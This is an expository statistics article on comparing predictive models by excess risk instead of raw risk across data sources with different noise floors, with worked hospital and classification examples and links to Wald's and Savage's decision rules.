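# Comparing models by excess risk across data distributions with different noise

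## Risk, noise and excess risk

Excess risk is the gap between a predictive model's average error on a source of data and the lowest average error achievable there. Statisticians use it to separate mistakes that a better model would avoid from those that no model could avoid. The distinction matters when people judge one model on several sources of data, because some sources are harder to predict than others. For example, a diagnostic model may serve several hospitals, and a language model learns from both encyclopedias and web forums. People choosing a single model for all the sources can compare candidates by their average errors or by their excess risks, and the two methods can lead to different choices.

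Medicine is a typical case. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) point out that no fixed protocol determines which tests a patient gets, and that the precision of the same test varies with the equipment and the people performing it. Separate models for each group of patients cost more to monitor and maintain, so a hospital has a practical reason to use one model for all patients, including those whose records contain little information.

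### Loss and risk

A loss function turns one prediction and one outcome into a number that measures the mistake. With squared loss, a model $f$ that sees inputs $x$ and predicts $f(x)$ when the outcome is $y$ incurs a loss of $(y - f(x))^2$. A distribution, written $P$, is a source of data with its own statistical pattern, for example the patients of one hospital. The risk of the model on that distribution is its expected loss over all the cases that the distribution could produce:

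$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[\ell(Y, f(X))\big]$$

where $\ell$ stands for whichever loss function is in use.

Suppose two hospitals, A and B, use the same model to predict how severe a patient's illness will be in three months, on a scale from 0 to 40. The model's only input is one blood test. For simplicity, suppose every patient has the same test result, so the model predicts 22 for all of them. At hospital A, half the patients score 19 and half score 21. The squared errors are 9 and 1, so the risk is their average, 5. At hospital B, half score 20 and half score 26, so the squared errors are 4 and 16 and the risk is 10.

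*White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) states that both the risk and the excess risk remain unknown in practice. For a real hospital, people can instead compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss on a sample of patients.

### The error that no model can remove

Hospital B's risk is twice hospital A's, even though the prediction of 22 is closer to the average score at B (23) than at A (20). The risk is higher at B because its patients' scores vary more around their average.

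Squared loss makes it possible to split these two effects exactly. Let $m_P(x)$ be the conditional mean, the average outcome among cases from $P$ with inputs $x$. Any outcome is then $Y = m_P(X) + \varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ averages zero for every value of the inputs. Substitute this into the loss and expand the square:

$$(Y - f(X))^2 = \varepsilon^2 + 2\varepsilon\,\big(m_P(X) - f(X)\big) + \big(m_P(X) - f(X)\big)^2$$

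Now take expectations. For fixed inputs the difference $m_P(X) - f(X)$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ averages zero, so the middle term vanishes. Writing $\sigma_P^2$ for the variance of the noise leaves

$$R_P(f) = \sigma_P^2 + \mathbb{E}_P\big[(m_P(X) - f(X))^2\big]$$

The first term does not depend on $f$. The second is the mean squared distance between the model and the conditional mean, so it is never negative and is zero when the two are equal. The lowest risk any predictor can reach is therefore $\sigma_P^2$, the noise floor of the distribution, which textbooks call the Bayes risk. Subtracting it from the model's risk leaves the mean squared distance.

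At hospital A the noise variance is 1 and the model misses the mean by 2 points, so its risk is $1 + 4 = 5$ and its excess risk is 4. At hospital B the noise variance is 9 and the model misses the mean by 1 point, so its risk is $9 + 1 = 10$ and its excess risk is 1. The model's risk is higher at B, but its excess risk is higher at A. Noise is called heterogeneous when the noise floor differs between distributions, as it does here.

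Other losses have noise floors too. For example, a classifier that labels each patient ill or healthy might incur a loss of 1 for each wrong answer. If 70% of the patients with certain readings are ill, the best rule is to call them all ill, which is wrong 30% of the time, so the noise floor for these patients is 0.3. A rule that calls them all healthy has a risk of 0.7 and an excess risk of 0.4.

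"Noise" here covers everything about the outcome that the inputs leave undetermined, whether or not it is random in nature, so the noise floor can change when the inputs change. Suppose hospital B begins to record age as well. Five in six of its younger patients score 20 and the sixth scores 26, while the older half of its patients show the reverse pattern. The younger group averages 21 and the older group 25, each with a variance of 5. The patients are the same, but the noise floor has dropped from 9 to 5. Konti and colleagues proved more generally that if two groups describe the same population and one has extra tests on record, that group's lowest achievable loss is no higher than the other's, provided that its models can ignore the extra tests.

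### The best model in a class

In practice people choose from a limited set of models, for instance all linear formulas or all neural networks of one design. This set is the model class, $\mathcal{F}$. The best-in-class risk on a distribution is the lowest risk that a model in the class reaches there, $\inf_{g \in \mathcal{F}} R_P(g)$. (The symbol inf, for infimum, means the minimum, or the value that the risks approach if no model quite attains it.)

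The best-in-class risk can lie above the noise floor. Let hospital B record age, but let the model class contain only models that ignore it. The best of them predicts 23 for everybody and has a risk of 9, although a predictor that used age could reach 5. The original model, with its prediction of 22, still has a risk of 10. *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks* (2024) divides such a total into three parts, which in this case are

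$$10 = \underbrace{1}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{4}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{5}_{\text{Bayes error}}$$

Estimation error is the difference in risk between the model and the best model in its class. Approximation error is the difference in risk between the best model in the class and the best possible predictor. The noise floor is also called the Bayes error.

The term "excess risk" can therefore refer to either of two differences. *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks* adds estimation and approximation error, which gives 5 at hospital B. Many other authors subtract the best-in-class risk, which gives 1. Here, "reference level" means whichever number is subtracted. The choice of reference level can change which hospital has the larger excess risk. If age makes no difference to severity at hospital A, the model's excess risk there is 4 under either definition,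 which is less than 5 but more than 1. The two definitions agree when the class contains the conditional mean. Under that condition, Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025), in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, obtain the squared-distance formula above separately for every distribution they consider.

The best model in the class also usually differs between distributions. Given only the blood test, the best prediction is 20 at hospital A and 23 at hospital B, so a model whose input doesn't include the hospital cannot make the best prediction at both.

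### Two criteria

Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the collection of distributions on which the model has to perform. The worst-case risk criterion is to choose the model whose largest risk over the collection is smallest:

$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; R_P(f)$$

Machine-learning researchers call this distributionally robust optimization, or DRO, and group DRO when the collection is a finite list of groups. The worst-case excess risk criterion applies the same rule after a subtraction:

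$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \; \max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \Big[ R_P(f) - \inf_{g \in \mathcal{F}} R_P(g) \Big]$$

For the two hospitals with the blood test alone, both problems can be solved exactly if any number is allowed as a prediction. Worst-case risk is smallest at a prediction of about 22.83, where the two risks are equal. Worst-case excess risk is smallest at 21.5, halfway between the two averages.

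| Prediction | Risk at A | Risk at B | Excess risk at A | Excess risk at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 (original model) | 5 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 22.83 (smallest worst-case risk) | 9.03 | 9.03 | 8.03 | 0.03 |
| 21.5 (smallest worst-case excess risk) | 3.25 | 11.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Subtracting the reference levels can change the chosen model only because the objective is a maximum. Konti and colleagues observe that minimizing a weighted average of the risks, with fixed weights, gives the same model with or without the subtraction, because the weighted reference levels add up to a constant that does not depend on $f$.

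Freni and colleagues proved, for squared loss, that the largest excess risk over all mixtures of a finite list of distributions equals the largest over the list itself. The corresponding result for raw risk was already known. If a new clinic draws half its patients from A's population and half from B's, the original model has a risk of 7.5 there and the best single prediction (21.5) has a risk of 7.25, so the excess is only 0.25. No other mixture of the two populations raises the model's excess above 4, its value at A.

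### Wald's rule and Savage's

Both criteria are older than machine learning. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) treated statistics as a problem of choosing a procedure without knowing which distribution generates the data. Wald's loss is zero for a correct decision and positive for a wrong one, and the risk of a procedure is its expected loss plus the expected cost of collecting observations. A minimax solution minimizes the largest risk over all possible distributions. Wald thought this reasonable when prior probabilities for the distributions do not exist or the experimenter does not know them.

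The statistician Leonard Savage, reviewing Wald's book in 1951, proposed applying the rule to a difference instead. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, defines this difference in terms of income. For each possible state of the world, it is the income a person could attain by acting with full knowledge of that state, minus the income from the chosen act. Savage's rule is to choose the act that makes the largest such difference as small as possible.

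One of Savage's examples shows which terms cancel in the subtraction. A person faces three coins, one of a different denomination from the other two, and has to guess whether the odd one is a penny or a dime. A wrong guess costs 8, and inspecting a coin first costs 1. The person also pays a tax of 10 if the odd coin is a penny and receives a bonus of 20 if it is a dime. The tax and the bonus change the person's income a good deal, but no decision affects them, so they cancel, as the noise floor of a hospital does.

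Savage claimed "little or no originality" for the idea because Wald had regarded problems where the best attainable income is zero in every state as typical, and the two rules coincide in such problems. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, states more generally that maximin, which is Wald's rule stated for welfare instead of loss, agrees with minimax regret in special cases, particularly when the best attainable welfare is the same in every state. For the hospitals, this means equal reference levels. If A and B both had a noise floor of 9, subtracting it would lower every entry by 9 and change no ranking.

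### From decision theory to distribution shift

Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, applied Savage's rule to training a model on one distribution and using it on another. The learner has a sample from the training distribution and must pick a model before knowing the test distribution. The possible test distributions are reweightings of the training distribution. For example, if half the training records come from hospital A and half from hospital B, giving every record from A a weight of 2 and every record from B a weight of 0 produces A's distribution. Other weights produce other mixes of patients.

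Test distributions correspond to Savage's states of the world in decision theory, and models correspond to acts. Agarwal and Zhang subtract the best-in-class risk and allow for a class that does not contain the best possible predictor. They call the method minimax regret optimization and compare it with DRO, using a small two-distribution example in which the two criteria select different models. Later work that uses their formulation includes that of Freni and colleagues for random forests (predictors that average many decision trees) and Konti and colleagues for groups of patients with different tests.

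### Other things called regret

Decision theorists call Savage's difference "regret", and Agarwal and Zhang use the word interchangeably with "excess risk". "Regret" has at least two other established meanings.

In online learning, where an algorithm makes predictions one after another and sees each outcome before the next, regret is a running total. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, introduces it with a guessing game. In each of $T$ rounds a player guesses a hidden number between 0 and 1 and pays the squared error. If the numbers came from a fixed distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, a player who knew the distribution would still pay $\sigma^2 T$ on average, so it is natural to subtract that amount from the player's total. This is the noise-floor subtraction again. Orabona then drops the assumption that any distribution exists and subtracts the total loss of the best single guess in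 hindsight:

$$\text{Regret}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (g_t - y_t)^2 \; - \; \min_{0 \le c \le 1} \; \sum_{t=1}^{T} (c - y_t)^2$$

where $g_t$ is the guess and $y_t$ the number in round $t$, and $c$ is a guess that stays the same in every round. A player who always guesses the average of the past numbers has a regret of at most $4 + 4\ln T$, whatever the numbers are. Over 1,000 rounds that is about 32, or 0.03 per round. Cumulative regret of this kind belongs to a sequence of changing predictions on one stream of data. The regret in the worst-case excess risk criterion belongs to one fixed model, and the maximum runs over distributions.

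In psychology, regret is the feeling a person has on learning that another choice would have turned out better. Some economists include anticipated regret in their models of choice, as Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden did in 1982. Excess risk involves no feeling, and no one ever has to learn how large it was. Savage wrote "loss" instead of "regret", which he found "charged with emotion" and likely to suggest that the person always learns of the loss. The name "regret" remained in use and seems to go back to the mathematician John Milnor, in 1951.

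## The argument for comparing models by excess risk

Agarwal and Zhang support their criterion with an example small enough to check by hand. One distribution always yields 0.1, and the other yields 0 or 1 with equal probability. The class contains only two models, one that always predicts 0.3 and one that always predicts 0.6. The loss is squared error.

On the constant distribution, the risks are $0.2^2 = 0.04$ and $0.5^2 = 0.25$. The coin has a mean of 0.5 and a noise variance of 0.25, so the risk is $0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29$ for the model 0.3 and $0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26$ for the model 0.6. The excess risks in the table are these risks minus the best-in-class risk, which is 0.04 on the constant and 0.26 on the coin.

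| Model | Risk on the constant | Risk on the coin | Largest risk | Excess on the constant | Excess on the coin | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

The worst-case risk criterion selects the model 0.6, which lowers the risk on the coin by 0.03 and raises it on the constant by 0.21 compared with the model 0.3. The worst-case excess risk criterion selects 0.3, which is equally far from the two means. Subtracting the noise floors (0 for the constant and 0.25 for the coin) instead of the best-in-class risks also selects 0.3, whose largest excess is 0.04, compared with 0.25 for 0.6.

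Worst-case risk selects 0.6 only because the coin is so noisy. If we replace the coin with a source that has the same mean and noise variance $v$, the largest risk of model 0.3 is $v + 0.04$, and the largest risk of model 0.6 is the greater of 0.25 and $v + 0.01$. Worst-case risk therefore selects 0.3 when $v$ is below 0.21 and 0.6 when $v$ is above it, although each model's distance from each mean stays the same. The excess risks in the table are the same for every $v$.

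When the class contains every weighted average of the two sources' best models, the effect of noise is gradual. Wang, Bühlmann and Guo (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Learning for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, studied squared loss on sources that share one distribution of inputs. They proved that the model with the smallest worst-case risk is a weighted average of the sources' conditional means. For two sources with conditional means $m_1$ and $m_2$ and noise variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, their general formula gives the first source a weight of

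$$q_1 = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2}{2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(m_1(X) - m_2(X))^2\big]}$$

or 0 or 1 if this number falls outside that range. (Their corollary for two sources omits the 2 in the denominator, which seems to be a slip.) For hospitals A and B, with averages of 20 and 23 and variances of 1 and 9, the weight on A is $1/2 - 8/18$, or about 0.056. This gives the prediction of 22.83 found earlier. If B's variance were 10 or more, A's weight would be zero and every patient would get B's average. With worst-case excess risk the noise terms drop out and each hospital has a weight of one half.

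*Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* (Mo, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes the same collapse for linear regression with any number of groups. If one group's irreducible error is at least as large as the total error its best model makes on each of the other groups, minimizing worst-case risk returns that group's best model.

Noise also affects whether a model's worst-case risk on the training distributions bounds its risk on new ones. Freni and colleagues consider new distributions with the same inputs as the training distributions and a conditional mean that is a weighted average of theirs. They proved that if the class contains all those averages, a model's excess risk on any of these new distributions is at most its largest excess risk on the training distributions, even if the noise differs. This guarantee does not hold for raw risk. For example, at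 a new hospital whose patients average 22 with a variance of 20, the original model has a risk of 20, twice its largest risk at A and B, but an excess risk of zero.

### Four premises

The example suggests a general argument, which needs four premises:

1. On each distribution, a model's risk is the sum of a reference level and an excess.
2. No candidate can lower the reference level.
3. A criterion for choosing among candidates should respond only to what the choice affects.
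4. A unit of excess risk counts the same on every distribution.

Someone who accepts all four and wants to guard against the worst case should minimize the largest excess risk.

Excess risk is risk minus the noise floor, so risk is the sum of the two by definition. For squared loss, excess risk also equals the mean squared distance between the model's predictions and the conditional mean.

By definition, no candidate's risk can be lower than the noise floor or the best-in-class risk while the inputs, the model class and the distribution stay fixed. In practice they may change. For example, a hospital could buy a more precise test, which would lower the floor. The model's predictions could also change the distribution, for instance by leading doctors to treat patients differently. The premise is about choosing among given models for a given source, and doesn't imply that nobody can change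 the floor.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which decision theorists have formalized. Milnor (1951), in *Games Against Nature*, studied decision criteria by asking which axioms they satisfy. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) takes the same approach, using a table whose rows are strategies and whose columns are states of nature. An axiom called "bonus invariance" requires that adding a constant to every entry in one column should not change the recommended strategy. In a table of risks, raising the noise of a source adds a constant to every entry in that source's column. Worst-case excess risk satisfies the axiom, but worst-case risk violates it, as the switch at $v = 0.21$ demonstrates.

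A related axiom in *Maximin Safety* (2015) requires the ranking of two acts to stay the same when both are mixed with a third act. Minimax regret satisfies this axiom, but maximin utility does not. Suppose that a separate system, which always predicts 0.9, makes half of the predictions in the example above, and that the person choosing between 0.3 and 0.6 controls only the other half. The separate system has a risk of 0.64 on the constant and 0.41 on the coin. Averaging these with the candidates' own risks gives 0.34 on the constant and 0.35 on the coin for the candidate 0.3, and 0.445 and 0.335 for the candidate 0.6. The candidate 0.3 now has the lower worst-case risk, although 0.6 had the lower one when the candidates made all the predictions. Both candidates' excess risks have halved, so their order by excess risk is unchanged.

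In *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024) argue for the same conclusion from the purpose of a loss function. On a single distribution, people minimize squared loss because it brings the model as close as possible to the conditional mean, which nobody observes directly. This works because the noise term is the same for every candidate model. But the noise term can differ a lot between distributions, so the model with the smallest worst-case loss need not be the one with the smallest worst-case distance from the conditional mean. If loss was just a stand-in for that distance, it makes sense to compare distances. This argument is weaker for people who care about the loss itself, such as an insurer that pays for every error whatever its cause.

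Some reasonable goals also violate the third premise. Suppose a regulator approves only models whose risk is below 0.27 on every source. Then 0.6 passes and 0.3 fails, even though neither model can avoid 0.25 of the error on the coin. The premise is safest when harm rises in proportion to risk. If one more error does greater harm to people who already suffer many, the floor matters to the choice even though no choice of model can change it. Agarwal and Zhang themselves give a case with three models in which they find that the one chosen by worst-case risk is "arguably" the right one.

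### Averages and maxima

None of the four premises implies that models should be compared on their worst distribution. Someone could accept all four and minimize an average with fixed weights instead. Subtracting reference levels would then be unnecessary, because it lowers every model's average by the same amount. With equal weights on the constant and the coin, 0.3 has an average risk of 0.165 and 0.6 has 0.255, a gap of 0.09. Their average excess risks are 0.015 and 0.105, which also differ by 0.09.

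Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2015) make this point about regression on pooled data in *Maximin effects in inhomogeneous large-scale data*, calling it "inconsequential" whether one minimizes the residuals or maximizes the explained variance. A hospital group that wants the smallest total error over all its patients can therefore weight each hospital by its number of patients, without estimating noise floors.

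A maximum puts all the weight on the distribution with the highest score, so the weights are not fixed and depend partly on the reference levels. For the model 0.3, the coin has the highest score under both criteria. For the model 0.6, the coin has the highest raw risk, but the constant has the highest excess risk. This difference causes the reversal in the example.

In the hospital example, where any number is allowed as a prediction, each worst-case solution also minimizes some weighted average of the risks. The weights are about 0.056 and 0.944 for worst-case risk, and one half each for worst-case excess risk. Subtracting the reference levels changes the result only by changing these weights. When the class is a short list of models, such weights may not exist. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) contains an example in which no assignment of probabilities to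 scenarios leads to the minimax regret choice. The same happens when three models have excess risks of (0, 0.10), (0.10, 0) and (0.06, 0.06) on two sources. The third model has the smallest worst-case excess risk, and its weighted average is always 0.06. For any pair of weights that add up to one, at least one of the other two models averages 0.05 or less, so no weighted average selects the third.

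### Equal excess under unequal noise

The fourth premise is that excess risks are comparable between distributions. Agarwal and Zhang write that regret is comparable "in a more robust manner than the risk" because subtraction removes the variance due to noise. This is exactly true for squared loss with additive noise. Freni and colleagues point out that if the class contains every conditional mean, the model with the smallest worst-case excess risk does not depend on the noise variances and is the one that would have the smallest worst-case risk if there were no noise.

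Classification is different. Suppose each case has a clean label, ill or healthy, and that the recorded label is the opposite of the clean one with probability $h$, independently of everything else. A model disagrees with the clean label at rate $d$. It makes an error against the recorded label in two situations: it disagrees with the clean label and no flip occurs, or it agrees and a flip occurs. Adding the two probabilities gives

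$$d(1-h) + (1-d)h = h + (1-2h)d$$

For $h$ below one half, the lowest possible error is $h$, which a model reaches by always matching the clean label. The excess risk is $(1-2h)d$, so noise still shrinks the excess after the subtraction. For $d = 0.1$, the excess is 0.09 on a source with $h = 0.05$ and 0.04 on a source with $h = 0.3$. A model would have to disagree with 22.5% of the clean labels on the noisier source to have an excess risk of 0.09 there.

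This can change which model is chosen. In the table below, both criteria compare two classifiers on these two sources.

| Classifier | Disagreement where $h = 0.05$ | Disagreement where $h = 0.3$ | Largest error | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Y | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.08 |

Worst-case excess risk selects Y, even though Y gets a fifth of the clean labels wrong on the noisy source, whereas worst-case raw risk selects X. So raw risk can give a noisy source too much influence, and excess risk can give it too little.

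Whether that is a fault depends on where the flips come from. If clerks enter the wrong diagnosis 30% of the time, the clean label is the patient's true condition, and a model with $d = 0.1$ misjudges 100 patients in every 1,000 at both sources. The difference between 0.09 and 0.04 is then an artifact of bad records. But the flips may also be real, for example if patients with certain readings recover 70% of the time and otherwise get worse. A model that predicts the less likely outcome for 100 such patients gets 70 of them wrong, while the best model would get 30 wrong, so 40 of the errors are avoidable. At the source with $h = 0.05$, the corresponding numbers are 95 and 5, which makes 90 avoidable errors. In this case the excess risk correctly measures the avoidable errors, and the model does make fewer of them at the noisy source.

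Most exact results on this subject are for squared loss. *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier work on maximin effects and minimax regret relied on closed-form solutions, which are unavailable for the cross-entropy loss common in classification. Noise may not cancel as neatly with that loss as it does in regression.

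### Losses in different units

Differences in scale can also make excess risks hard to compare. Suppose hospital B records severity on a scale from 0 to 400 while A keeps its scale from 0 to 40. When the same predictions are multiplied by ten for B, their squared errors there become 100 times as large. The original model's excess risk at B rises from 1 to 100, while at A it stays at 4. The prediction with the smallest worst-case excess moves from 21.5 to about 22.73 on A's scale, almost as close to B's average as the prediction that worst-case risk selected. Subtracting a constant cannot correct for a multiplied scale. The axioms quoted here from the TU Delft slides don't address this problem either. They require the recommended strategy to stay the same when every entry in the table is multiplied by one positive constant, but they place no such condition on multiplying a single column.

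If both scales measure the same thing, converting B's scores back solves the problem. But some scales, such as a severity score and the number of days in hospital, have no obvious conversion between them. In such cases, people can divide the excess risk by a quantity with the same unit.

*Worst-case low-rank approximations* (Fries, Reichstein and colleagues, 2026) divides excess risk by total variance. Its subject is principal component analysis, which compresses $p$ measurements into a smaller number $k$ of shared directions and reconstructs the original data from them. Excess risk is the reconstruction error on a source using the shared directions, minus the error using that source's own best ones. Noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in every measurement adds $(p-k)\sigma^2$ to both errors, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. But it also adds $p\sigma^2$ to the total variance,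 so the normalized excess still depends on the noise. For example, if ten measurements have a total variance of 10 before noise, adding noise of variance 1 to each doubles the total variance and halves the normalized excess.

Fries and colleagues applied the normalized criterion to daily measurements of carbon dioxide, water vapor and energy exchange from a global network of towers, with large climate regions as the sources. They compared it with ordinary principal component analysis on the pooled data over 20 divisions of the regions into training and test sets. The share of variance explained in the worst region rose by a median of 25.6% in the training regions and 16.6% in the test regions, while average performance in the training regions fell by a median of 7.5%. Because the comparison was with pooling, it doesn't separate the benefit of subtracting a reference level from the benefit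 of focusing on the worst region.

Another possible divisor is the gap between a trivial model and the noise floor. Writing $R_P^*$ for the noise floor and $t$ for the trivial model, the score is

$$S_P(f) = \frac{R_P(f) - R_P^*}{R_P(t) - R_P^*}$$

This ratio is 0 for the best possible predictor and 1 for the trivial model, whatever unit the loss is measured in. It also removes the dependence on noise in the label-flip example. Guessing by coin toss has an error of one half, so the gap is $1/2 - h$, and dividing $(1-2h)d$ by it leaves $2d$. A model with $d = 0.1$ therefore scores 0.2 on both sources. For squared loss with additive noise, if the trivial model predicts the distribution's average for every input, the gap is the variance of the conditional mean, which the noise does not affect.

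Dividing by the gap causes problems when the gap is tiny. In the original hospital example, all patients have the same test result, so no prediction beats the average and the score divides by zero. If test results varied a little and the conditional mean had a variance of 0.01, an excess risk of 4 would become a score of 400. At a hospital where the conditional mean has a variance of 100, the same excess risk would become a score of 0.04. The worst-case criterion would then concentrate on the places where the inputs are least informative, much like the behavior that subtraction was meant to prevent. Normalizing also discards information when the original unit is meaningful. A two-point error in a patient's severity may matter equally at both hospitals, however easy the patients are to predict.

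Agarwal and Zhang propose a version of their method that uses the data to rescale each distribution's regret. This rescaling has a separate purpose, which is to give tighter guarantees when some distributions are harder to learn from the sample. No divisor is right for every purpose, so choosing one means deciding how much an error on one distribution should count relative to an error on another.

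### Gain over a fixed baseline

Excess risk measures how far a model is from the best. One can also measure how far it has come from a fixed starting point, such as a model that always predicts zero. Meinshausen and Bühlmann do this for regression. After centering the outcomes so that they average zero, they define the explained variance of a model as the risk of the zero prediction minus the risk of the model:

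$$V_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[Y^2\big] - \mathbb{E}_P\big[(Y - f(X))^2\big]$$

Their maximin effect is the linear model whose smallest explained variance over the distributions is as large as possible.

Additive noise raises both terms by the same amount and cancels, as it does for excess risk, so the first three premises do not single out excess risk. Bonus invariance holds for any method that subtracts a number that rises one for one with the noise floor, as the risk of a fixed baseline does. The two methods differ only in comparisons between distributions, because an excess risk of zero means that a model can do no better on that source, while a gain of zero means that it has done no better than the baseline.

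The two-hospital example shows how much the baseline matters. Each row of the table gives the prediction that a worst-case criterion selects when a different baseline is subtracted from each hospital's risk.

| Number subtracted at each hospital | Prediction selected |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.83 |
| Risk of predicting 0 | 20 |
| Risk of predicting 22 | 22 |
| Risk of predicting 30 | 23 |
| Noise floor | 21.5 |

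Changing the noise would alter only the first row. In the three baseline rows, the selected prediction is the point between the two averages that is nearest to the baseline. Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved a general form of this for linear models. When all sources have the same input distribution, the maximin effect is the weighted average of their coefficients that is closest to zero, so it is zero if zero is one of those averages. Wang and colleagues show that minimizing the largest excess risk instead finds the center of the smallest circle enclosing the sources' conditional means.

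Mo and colleagues object that the maximin effect is pulled towards the baseline. In their example, two groups have slopes of 1 and −1, and both methods give a slope of 0. If 3 is added to both slopes, making them 4 and 2, minimising worst-case excess risk gives a slope of 3, but the maximin effect is only 2. A slope of 2 is best for one group but has an excess risk of 4 on the other if the input has a variance of 1. If any group has a slope of zero, the maximin effect is zero regardless of the other groups.

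For some purposes the pull toward the baseline is an advantage. Meinshausen and Bühlmann want to avoid models that do worse than a constant prediction, and a model whose smallest gain is positive never does. Their criterion is also less sensitive to outlying sources that are farther from the baseline than the rest. If a third hospital with an average of 40 joined the other two, the prediction with the smallest worst-case excess would rise from 21.5 to 30, while the maximin choice with a baseline of zero would remain 20. If a hospital already predicts 22 for everybody and will accept a replacement only if it is at least as good at both sites, it should use 22 as its baseline. The criterion then correctly selects the current model, since any other number does worse at A or at B.

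A fixed baseline may also make computation easier. Wang and colleagues let the user restrict which mixtures of the sources the future data could come from. They found that maximizing the smallest gain remains a simple quadratic problem for any convex restriction, whereas minimizing the largest excess risk is NP-hard in general. Minimizing the largest excess risk is still tractable when every mixture is possible, and the answer for the two hospitals is again 21.5.

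## What counts as the best achievable risk, and how it is estimated

Calculating excess risk requires a reference level for each distribution. In the hospital and coin examples, the level follows from the stated probabilities, but a real hospital must estimate it from its records. The hospital must also choose which quantity to estimate as the reference level: the noise floor, the best-in-class risk, or the risk of a separately trained reference model.

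### Three reference levels

In Agarwal and Zhang's example of the constant and the coin, subtracting the noise floors (0 and 0.25) selects the same model as subtracting the best-in-class risks (0.04 and 0.26). The two methods can select different models when the class is larger. The table adds a third model that always predicts 0.35. It is not the best model on either source, so the best-in-class risks stay the same.

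| Model | Above noise floor, constant | Above noise floor, coin | Above best-in-class risk, constant | Above best-in-class risk, coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.35 | 0.0625 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0.0125 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0 |

Subtracting the noise floors selects 0.3, whose largest excess is 0.04. Subtracting the best-in-class risks selects 0.35, whose largest excess is 0.0225. The results differ because no model in the class comes closer than 0.2 to the constant, and the best-in-class risk includes that error while the noise floor does not.

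The best-in-class risk suits someone who cannot change the class, such as a hospital that must choose from a list of approved models. A developer who can add models may prefer the noise floor, which also shows how much error a richer class could remove. Another drawback of the best-in-class risk is that adding a model can change it, and so change how the existing models rank.

In practice people know neither quantity, so they may train a separate model on each source and subtract that model's risk. Some methods for weighting text sources in language-model training instead use a single reference model for all the sources. A model trained on one source usually has a higher risk than the best in its class, because it learns from a finite sample. Suppose hospital B has records of nine patients and predicts their average score for everybody. The average of $n$ scores with variance $\sigma^2$ has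 a variance of $\sigma^2/n$, so its expected risk on new patients is $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2/n$. At hospital B this is $9 + 1 = 10$, the same as the original model's risk. The original model therefore has an average excess of zero relative to this reference, although predicting 23 would lower its risk by 1.

If the hospital instead measured the loss of the average on the same nine patients, the expected result would be $\sigma^2 - \sigma^2/n$, or 8. This is too low, because no other single prediction fits those nine patients better. Some training algorithms use an estimate of this kind, including the two-stage method in *Efficient Algorithms for Empirical Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond* (2024), which first approximates the lowest average loss on each group's sample.

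### How the recorded inputs set the level

The reference level also depends on which inputs a source records. Konti and colleagues prove that extra tests cannot raise the lowest achievable loss. They take any model for the group with fewer tests and apply it to the group with more, ignoring the extra tests. The model's loss is the same in both groups because they describe the same population, so the shared tests and outcomes have the same distribution. The best model for the group with more tests is therefore at least as good as any model for the group with fewer.

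The assumption of a single population matters in medicine because doctors may order more tests for patients whose condition is unclear. Those patients could have a higher noise floor than others despite their longer records.

Konti and colleagues also built synthetic data in which the effect of the inputs is large. Every patient comes from the same population and has one of three equally likely outcomes. The loss is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave the true outcome. A model that ignores the tests therefore has a loss of $\log 3$, or 1.10. Four groups record different combinations of four tests. The group with the two noisiest tests has a noise floor of 1.01, only slightly below the loss from ignoring the tests. The floors of the other groups are 0.33, 0.40 and, for the group that records all four tests, 0.15.

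### Estimating the level from held-out patients

For real data, Konti and colleagues estimate the level of each group by nested cross-validation, which means that one round of cross-validation takes place inside another. The steps for one group are:

1. Divide the group's training patients into five parts, or folds, and set one fold aside.
2. Compare 14 candidate models on the other four folds. To do this, divide those patients into three parts, train each candidate on two of them, measure its loss on the third, and rotate.
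3. Train the candidate with the lowest average loss on all four folds, and record its loss on each patient in the fold set aside.
4. Set aside each of the other folds in turn, repeat steps 2 and 3, and average all the recorded losses. This gives the raw estimate.
5. Draw 4,000 new samples from the recorded losses, with replacement, and average each one. The spread of these averages indicates how uncertain the raw estimate is. Half the width of the interval that holds nearly all of them is the margin.
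6. Subtract the margin from the raw estimate, and use zero if the result is negative.

The candidates include a constant prediction, a joint model trained on all the groups, and linear models and small neural networks, some of them trained only on the group's own patients. The double loop uses different patients to pick the best candidate and to score it. The winner's score is usually partly luck, so using the same patients for both would make the estimate too low.

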